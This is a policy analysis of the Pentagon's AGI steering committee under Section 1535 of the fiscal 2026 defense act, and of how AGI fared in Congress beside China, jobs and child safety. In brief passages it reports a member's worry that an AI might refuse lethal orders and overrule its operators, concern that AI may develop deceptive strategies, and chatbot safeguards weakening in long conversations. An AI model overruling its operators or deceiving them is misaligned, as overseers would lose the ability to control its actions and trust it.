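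The change in the wording on adversaries is small but sensible, because Rounds's text presupposed that adversaries aimed to achieve AGI, and the US-China commission had not shown that China had this goal. The new phrase, "any pursuit," allows the committee to report that it found none.

### Who asked for the changes?

Americans for Responsible Innovation says it "helped shape" both chambers' versions but doesn't specify what wording it wanted. Rounds does not appear to have publicly explained why he proposed the committee or what he thought of the revisions.

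The negotiators left no public account of why they made these changes, so the reasons given here are guesses from the text. Loans and purchase commitments can be expensive, and the negotiators may not have wanted the Pentagon to plan for them when nobody knew what it would be buying. They may have taken AGI out of the committee's name because the term is disputed, or because they wanted the committee to work on dangerous systems that fall short of AGI. The added language on risk fits with the act's several other provisions on testing and securing AI.

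Outside groups welcomed the committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it as a safety measure, a way to govern powerful AI before it exists. The group also saw it as a way to get AGI into the military, predicting that the country would "not fall behind in adopting the new technology."

The Congressional Research Service's one-sentence summary of Section 1535 for members of Congress described a committee to shape strategy on advanced AI. It didn't mention AGI, although the term is in the law.

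### Who sits on the committee

The committee's co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defense, who runs the department from day to day, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The law names 11 other members. Six are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. Four are the under secretaries in charge of research, weapons buying, intelligence and the budget, and the last is the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary of defense can add others from the department and from "innovation centers" that work with it.

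If the committee decided that the military needed a particular safeguard, its members could act on that decision because they include the officials who write contracts and budgets. The committee has no seat for an outside scientist or for the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The list of members also omits the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons. The secretary could add that official, but most of the members Congress chose buy, pay for or use military technology.

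### What it must deliver, and what it cannot do

The Pentagon committee's findings are due to the armed services and defense spending committees by January 31, 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which is more than S. 2938 would require of the Energy Department. It can put the rest in a classified annex, and much of the material on China will probably go there. The Pentagon committee expires on December 31, 2027.

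The report is due the day before the legal deadline for the president's fiscal 2028 budget, so its findings may come too late to affect the Pentagon's request. They would still arrive in time for Congress to use them in that year's defense act.

The committee has no power over private developers, so it can't make them submit a model for testing, report an accident or delay a release. The Pentagon does have some influence as a customer. Under Section 1513 of the same act, for example, it must write security requirements for contractors that develop or host AI for it. A company that sells nothing to the Pentagon could build AGI without any contact with the committee.

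The committee can't do much inside the Pentagon without its members' support. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the members already have full schedules and might hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. The committee has to meet only every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. It then has eleven months left and nothing more to deliver.

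The commentary also cites a more hopeful precedent, the Pentagon's use of similar committees to get action on software modernization and autonomous systems. Pentagon programs compete for senior leaders' attention, and a report to Congress gives those leaders a reason to consider AGI.

### Did the Pentagon set it up?

The law gave the secretary of defense until April 1, 2026, to establish the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by June 30 showing whether he had done so or whether the committee had met. No later announcement appears to have settled either question.

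This silence is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because Section 1535 didn't require it to announce anything. Congress did require briefings under two neighboring sections. The team that assesses AI models under Section 1533 must brief the armed services committees within 30 days of major steps, starting with its own creation, and a task force under Section 1534 owed a briefing by August 1.

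On March 3, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) described the committee then as "nascent." There is no public record of whether the briefing took place.

Banks also proposed a research agenda in the letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked which companies and scientists matter most to Chinese AI, how well the United States can predict what their models will do, and how Chinese leaders think about AGI and superintelligence. Lovely and Helberg had argued about that last question in 2024 with little evidence. Banks also asked how China might sabotage American AI projects and whether the United States could detect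 a secret data center from its power use, cooling or chip purchases.

Banks asked whether AI that improves AI could give one country an "enduring" lead and whether Chinese leaders were aiming for it. He did not ask what would happen if Americans lost control of such a system. He also wanted the Pentagon to prepare for both fast and slow progress, because nobody knew which to expect.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, is one of the committee's 13 named members. On May 14, six weeks after the deadline, he submitted testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither the steering committee nor AGI. Stanley wrote that AI had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February, and that the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents.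 He gave an example of agents searching the US Code to help the department meet legislative requirements "in record time." Officials mostly use testimony to make the case for their own programs, so the omission doesn't prove that the committee didn't exist, but it does suggest that the committee wasn't among the things he most wanted Congress to know about.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House and Senate armed services committees sent their defense bills for fiscal 2027 to their chambers on June 15, 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026; Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues describe provisions in these drafts on autonomous weapons, AI agents, procurement and adversaries' AI, but they mention no change to the steering committee.

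A separate proposal would have gone much further. In a March letter, the advocacy group With Honor Action asked senators to make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for AGI and to have the annual report on China's military cover AGI. The group wanted the AI chief to prepare the department for "highly advanced artificial intelligence" (With Honor Action, 2026). In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, who later cosponsored the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, used similar language in an amendment to the House bill. The overlap suggests that the group or its allies helped draft the amendment. There is less public information about who drafted Section 1535.

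The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the AI chief. The initiative would run war games about AGI crises, plan how to work with AI companies during such a crisis, and look for ways to protect model weights from foreign governments. It would have an analytical cell to follow Chinese progress. At least half of its technical staff would need a graduate degree in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Generals and admirals would take courses on AI, including on the difficulty of controlling it.

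Harrigan also restored a definition of AGI, which covers systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of fields, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. This is more useful to a military planner than Rounds's definition, because testers can compare a model with an expert hacker more easily than they can measure "human intelligence." But Harrigan would also have the department develop its own definitions for different levels of AGI, which might conflict with his.

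The amendment would also require the department to assess whether to create its own "centralized, highly secure" project to develop AGI. The US-China commission had asked Congress to fund a race to acquire AGI, while Harrigan asked only for a study of whether a government project would be worthwhile. It is unclear whether the House adopted his amendment. The amendment would not change the steering committee's duties. It would renumber the subsection of a 2019 law that Section 1535 cites for its definition of AI, but would not update the citation.

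### AGI as a capability to adopt

S. 2604 supports this reading. It called for a strategy to adopt AGI and directed the committee to consider how the Pentagon might help finance it. The final text is more cautiously worded, but it still includes "adoption" and measurable goals to guide spending. Congress also gave the work to the people who equip and command the armed forces. It did not include people who test whether AGI is dangerous, as it could have if that had been its main question.

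The Pentagon's conduct fits this reading even better. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment." Kraus therefore doubted that the act's separate framework for assessing AI models would turn out as safety-minded as its text. The doubt applies at least as much to Section 1535, which has fewer deadlines. In June, the president ordered the Pentagon to revise its buying procedures within 120 days so it could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, almost four months before the steering committee's report was due.

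In September, when several AI executives were calling for slower development, Stanley said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. On October 4, the day after the buying deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the country in the lead. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* lists Emil Michael among the force's leaders. Michael also sits on the steering committee as the Pentagon's research chief.

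Section 1535 covers the Pentagon's adoption of AGI but doesn't require it to develop AGI or to reach it before China does. Stanley testified that the department should use what private companies develop rather than compete with them, though he also described plans for large government data centers to train models on classified data.

### AGI as a contingency to study

Much of Section 1535 reads like contingency planning, which armed forces do for many events they neither want nor expect. It covers technologies that "could" lead to AGI and "any" pursuit of AGI by an adversary. The committee must prepare for an adversary's AGI as well as for the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. Congress gave the committee no money and required one report. If Congress had been determined to have AGI, it would probably have kept the purchase commitments, or at least paid for some staff.

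Although large military programs often begin with a study, most studies don't lead to such a program, and no successor to this committee is planned after 2027. The end date also fits poorly with an effort to acquire AGI. Sam Altman expected OpenAI to build AGI before January 2029, so even on his optimistic schedule the committee could expire a year too early. If Jack Clark was right that AGI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, the committee's report would come out at about the same time.

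The contingency reading explains the enacted text better, because Congress ordered analysis and plans and left every decision to buy for later, but what the Pentagon has done with AI since fits the adoption reading better. The committee's report should help show which purpose it took more seriously, particularly if the report contains a budget request for AGI or a plan for handling a system that ignores an override. Readers will first need to check what the report means by its terms, because Trump has told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, so a chapter on superintelligence could be about GenAI.mil.

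## AGI beside China, jobs and child safety in Congress's work on AI

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counts 37 sections on AI in the defense act for fiscal 2026. One covers the Pentagon's AGI committee, and others deal with drone supply chains, biological data and the use of AI at embassies. Outside the defense act, AGI also got less attention than other AI issues, mainly China, jobs and child safety. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts members, bills or laws.

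### What other people have counted

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025), published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers 147 laws and parts of laws on AI that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from defense acts, and the most common field was the military and public safety. Congress mostly ordered studies and assessments, supported research and training, or brought officials and companies together. The Observatory found very few provisions that placed concrete requirements on AI systems. AGI is not among the categories the analysis discusses.

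Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings that Blumenthal and Hawley held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. None of the hearings' titles mentions AGI, but it came up at three of the six.

*What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 LessWrong post, comes closest to counting the members of Congress who take AGI seriously. Its writer had one AI model look up every member's public statements on AI and another score them. Roughly 20 of the 535 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and the search found nothing substantial on AI from 151 others. In both parties, most members who discussed AI had China in mind.

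Even 20 may be too high, because about a third of the 21 members the post names are listed mainly for wanting to beat China. The post quotes Brett Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce chairman, as saying that winning "the war for AI" matters as much as the dollar's status as the world's reserve currency. He could say that without believing in AGI. The writer spot-checked the results and warned that the scores were noisy. The list would also miss any member who worries about AGI only in private.

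### Counting the bills

No published count seems to compare bills on AGI with bills on China, jobs or child safety. A rough count can be made from Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), in which the law firm summarizes about 190 AI bills from the 119th Congress. The August 3 edition does not contain the words "AGI," "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence," so the table uses a looser category for AGI, bills about dangers from the most powerful models. It also includes figures from the February edition, which has about 90 bills.

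| Subject | How the bills were found | February 2026 | August 2026 | Passed at least one chamber by August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful models | Reading the summaries | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| China | "China," "Chinese," "countries of concern," "entities of concern," "foreign adversary" | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Jobs | "Workforce," "workers," "layoffs," "labor market," "economic impacts" | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Children and intimate images | "Child," "kids," "minor," "youth," "age verification," "intimate," "sexually" | 9 | 19 | 3 |

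The word searches needed some correction by hand. For example, they picked up a bill on childhood cancer research, which has nothing to do with child safety, and missed the Chip Security Act's connection to China because Steptoe's summary doesn't mention the country. Someone else sorting the same bills might get slightly different numbers.

The tracker has larger problems too. Steptoe selects the bills, and it left out S. 2604, Mike Rounds's bill for an AGI committee. It included S. 2938, but its summary omits the part on superintelligence. The search therefore found no bills that mention AGI or superintelligence, although there were at least two. Steptoe also doesn't record committee votes, and it lists a bill as introduced even if Congress enacted much the same idea in another bill. For example, it lists the FIGHT China Act, on American investment in Chinese technology, as introduced, although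 the defense act for fiscal 2026 already lets the Treasury Department prohibit some of that investment.

About 140 of the bills fit none of the four subjects. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* describes proposals from July 2026 to use AI against tax fraud and to look for anomalies at Arizona border crossings. Of the 11 bills that had passed at least one chamber, four were about small businesses or the federal agency that serves them. One would have that agency add AI lessons to its training website. Bills like this cost little and face little opposition, so the number that pass is a poor measure of what members care about most.

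### China: chips, cloud computing and DeepSeek

American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, but smugglers get around them by shipping through other countries. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for advanced chips, above all a way to check where they are.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. A signal in an optical cable covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to go there and back. A chip sold to a data center in Malaysia but smuggled to Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

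Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has argued that building controls into them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. That objection is weaker if a chip can only report its location, because this is less dangerous to its owner than letting somebody else switch the chip off. Neither chamber had passed the bill by August 2026.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country, as iFlytek did after the US government blacklisted it. The Remote Access Security Act, from New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let the Commerce Department control access to chips over the internet as well as physical exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have passed the Senate.

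John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act on the day of their June 2025 hearing. Under the bill, a federal council would list AI from foreign adversaries, and agencies could not buy or use anything on the list. The bill hadn't passed either chamber by August 2026, but Congress had already enacted part of the idea. The defense act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the investment firm High Flyer. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that the act also keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies. These two bans don't cover most civilian agencies.

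Members who wanted to ban DeepSeek worried that the Chinese company might collect government data or slip propaganda into its chatbot's answers. Even a fairly weak chatbot could do both, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on AGI. The chip bills are harder to classify. Chips help the Chinese military and Chinese companies today, but training the most powerful models takes so many that anyone who expects AGI soon has a further reason to restrict chips.

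Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who sponsors a bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, has suggested that AGI may be the finish line in the race with China. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, cosponsors the House version of the Chip Security Act. According to a LessWrong post, he has become much more worried about AI over the last five years because living things evolve many deceptive strategies and AI may develop in a similar way.

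The Chip Security Act would also provide part of the chip tracking that Malo Bourgon had asked senators for in 2023. Bourgon wanted the tracking to prevent superintelligence, while Cotton wants it to keep chips from China. A member can vote for the bill without deciding whether Bourgon was right, so the China column of the table could include some concern about AGI, though it is hard to tell how much.

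### Jobs

In November 2025 Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. The idea is sensible because Congress otherwise has to guess at these numbers, but the reports would be hard to trust. If a bank laid off 200 people after buying an AI system, losing a large client and closing two branches, it could blame AI for all of the layoffs to impress investors, or for none of them to avoid bad publicity.

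Warner later proposed a less strict version, the Workforce Transparency Act. Reporting would be voluntary, and agencies couldn't hold it against a company that declined, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks AI bills. That might make the reports more candid, but the companies with the most layoffs would have the least reason to file them.

In October 2025, committee staff for Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's health and labor committee, published a much larger estimate. They reported that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They had used ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work in each occupation machines could take over. The results included 89% for fast food and counter workers and 47% for truck drivers.

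A language model has no special ability to forecast the labor market. It learned from articles and earlier studies about automation, so its answers probably repeat their assumptions, and a differently worded prompt might have produced a different total. The estimate also leaves out new jobs and much of what decides whether a job disappears. For example, a restaurant owner will replace a cashier with a screen only if the screen is cheaper and customers put up with it, and may then move the cashier to the kitchen.

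In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American payrolls grew by about 20 million over the next ten years. Sanders could still be right, because the AI of 2025 could do far more than the software of 2013, but that growth is a good reason not to treat a list of jobs that machines could do as a forecast of unemployment.

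The estimate that AI could replace 100 million jobs by 2035 also implies something close to AGI. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so that is roughly 60% of them. Machines that could replace that many workers would come close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, or at least a collection of narrower systems would have much the same effect. When Hawley introduced the layoffs bill, he cited forecasts of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. That range came from Dario Amodei, who was thinking of AI far more capable than the chatbots of 2025.

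Other fears about jobs have nothing to do with AGI. An illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator that can't drive a truck or do anyone's taxes. One advantage of the layoffs bill is that it would count these losses as well as any caused by AGI. Members who disagree about whether AGI is coming can still want a count of the jobs already lost to AI.

Sanders moved from concern about jobs to concern about superintelligence. In his 2025 report he recommended remedies for workers, such as a 32-hour week and a tax on companies that replace people with machines. In 2026 he proposed to halt construction of AI data centers until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release. Steptoe also lists Sanders's bill for a one-time tax that would put half the equity of large AI companies into a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. If the fund were worth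 $1 trillion, each American would get about $150 a year. In September he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence.

### Children and intimate images

On September 16, 2025, the day before Nancy Mace's hearing on AGI, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots. Matthew Raine of California and Megan Garcia of Florida, who had each lost a teenage son to suicide, testified. Raine's son Adam, 16, had confided in ChatGPT for months. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, 14, had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with invented characters. A mother from Texas testified anonymously about a son who had survived. All three families had sued, but no court had yet decided whether the chatbots were to blame.

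Parents could tell senators what had happened in their homes and show them the messages, while William Saunders, who had warned another Judiciary Committee subcommittee about AGI a year earlier, could only describe what might happen. Yet the two hearings dealt with partly related problems. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a small example of a system behaving in a way its developer didn't intend and didn't notice in time.

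Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages and have their chatbots disclose that they aren't human. The main objection is that companies can't identify children without also checking adults, who would have to hand over an identity document or a face scan to talk to a chatbot. That would be a real loss of privacy for people asking about an illness or a divorce.

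The same two senators had introduced S. 2938, on superintelligence, a month before the GUARD Act. Neither bill had passed the Senate by August 2026. The GUARD Act had gained a House version with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, but Steptoe lists no House version of S. 2938.

Other bills on children went further. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package sponsored by Guthrie. One part would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and not a person.

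The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only law in Steptoe's tracker. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it after teenage girls described how classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19. One of the two votes against it came from Eric Burlison, who that September read out I. J. Good's warning about an intelligence explosion.

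Civil liberties groups objected that platforms with 48 hours to decide would often delete lawful images to be safe. Cruz usually argues against rules for AI companies, but this law mostly regulates people who post images and the platforms that host them, and doesn't require AI developers to test or change their models.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, soon after users of xAI's chatbot Grok set off what Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* calls a global crisis over such images. The scandal probably sped up the vote but can't fully explain it, because the Senate had already passed an earlier version in 2024, which the House never passed.

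### The four subjects compared

| | AGI and the most powerful models | China | Jobs | Children and intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members engaged | Roughly 20, by the LessWrong count | Most members who discuss AI, by the same count | No count | No count |
| Largest vote on a separate bill | None | 369 to 22 in the House | None | 409 to 2 in the House |
| Passed one chamber | None | Remote Access Security Act | None | DEFIANCE Act, KIDS Act |
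| Enacted | A Pentagon committee to study and set policy on advanced AI, including AGI | Bans on DeepSeek at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies; limits on investment | None in the tracker | TAKE IT DOWN Act |

Members of Congress introduced more bills on jobs than on AGI, but no jobs bill in the tracker had passed either chamber. Congress did enact a provision on AGI, Section 1535, which set up a committee to write Pentagon policy on advanced AI and report to Congress. Both topics were well behind China and child safety in the number of bills and in enacted law.

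### Why some subjects got further

The child safety debate involved identifiable victims and their parents, which helps explain the votes on intimate images. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the jobs bills stalled even though people who lose their jobs are also identifiable and vote, and the DeepSeek ban became law without any victims.

Having a committee with a bill to pass seems to matter more. The armed services committees write a defense act every year, and it included most of the enacted China provisions and the one provision on AGI. Kraus observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has taken this route. Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services committee and could get AGI into its bill. In the Senate roadmap he helped write a year earlier, he could only ask "the relevant committees" to look into it. Guthrie had a similar advantage with the KIDS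 Act because he chairs the committee that handles most internet legislation. This explanation doesn't account for the jobs bills either, since labor has committees of its own, although those committees have no bill like the defense act to which they could attach the jobs bills.

Lobbying probably helps explain which China bills succeeded. Banning DeepSeek from the Pentagon costs American companies almost nothing and removes a competitor. The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies serve American buyers before exporting to countries of concern. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defense act after the Senate had included it. The limits on investment are a counterexample, since they succeeded even though American investors lose opportunities under them.

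It is harder to say how lobbying affected Congress's attention to AGI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That total includes lobbyists who mentioned only data centers or self-driving vehicles, and it doesn't show what anyone asked for. AI companies also disagree with each other and change their positions. Altman wanted licensing in 2023 but opposed prior approval in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

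Leach argues that the industry had a subtler influence through the witnesses at the Judiciary hearings, who overwhelmingly represented it and shaped how senators understood AI and which rules seemed possible. She is skeptical of AGI and considers its pursuit partly a product of hype. If she is right, companies may have brought up AGI more often than it deserved. That would suggest they weren't trying to keep it off the agenda, though the attention might have distracted from harms that were already happening.

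Jobs and AGI raise similar uncertainty about timing. Nobody knows whether mass unemployment will come in three years, in thirty, or never, and Congress usually responds to that kind of doubt by asking for information. Seven of the ten jobs bills in the tracker would mainly collect data, order a study or set up a commission, and the other three would support training. The Pentagon committee on AGI partly fits this pattern, because it must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI as well as write policy. Members can vote for a forecast or a study without deciding who is right. Intimate images and DeepSeek required no forecast, so Congress could write rules for them directly.

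### Did the order change in 2026?

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power." A report in Newsday mentions eight members, most of whom had different concerns. James Walkinshaw of Virginia was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about fake pornography, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. Dave Min of California feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on constituents.

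Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Hodan Omaar had argued against "God-like AI," said he didn't think AI would kill us. But he wanted the government to seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

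John McGuire of Virginia had the unusual worry that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. He wanted more obedient weapons, but the behavior he described, a machine overruling its operators, would also count as a loss of control under S. 2938.

The same committee had held a hearing on AI in June 2025. *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Republican majority's summary of that hearing, highlighted seven members, who discussed fraud, outdated computers, productivity, data centers, privacy and China. In that summary, none of them asked whether AI itself might be dangerous. In the report of the roundtable ten months later, fear was the main theme. Some of the contrast comes from who was writing, since a majority's press release promotes its own agenda and a reporter looks for drama,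 and the topics also differed. But the report attributes many members' anxiety to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release.

The two editions of Steptoe's tracker point to a similar but smaller change. The number of bills on the most powerful models rose from one to six between February and August, while the tracker's total roughly doubled, partly because Steptoe added older bills such as the Chip Security Act. Six is a small number, and it was still the lowest count among the four subjects.

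The new bills included the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The lesser-known Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would give AI companies an antitrust exemption so they could agree to delay releasing a high-risk model. Without the exemption, rivals who agreed to hold back their products might be breaking the law, even if they did it for safety. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would have developers give a government security center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. None of the six bills had received a floor vote as of August 3.

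The roundtable and the new bills are evidence that more members had come to fear powerful AI, but not that they had adopted the idea of AGI. Crane asked about destruction, and the new bills mention catastrophic risk, incidents and shutdowns. A member can worry about all of these without believing that a machine will soon match people at most tasks. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat at the roundtable, was more worried about his colleagues. He imagined Congress ten years later, when "the house is on fire," and had no faith that it would put guardrails in place.
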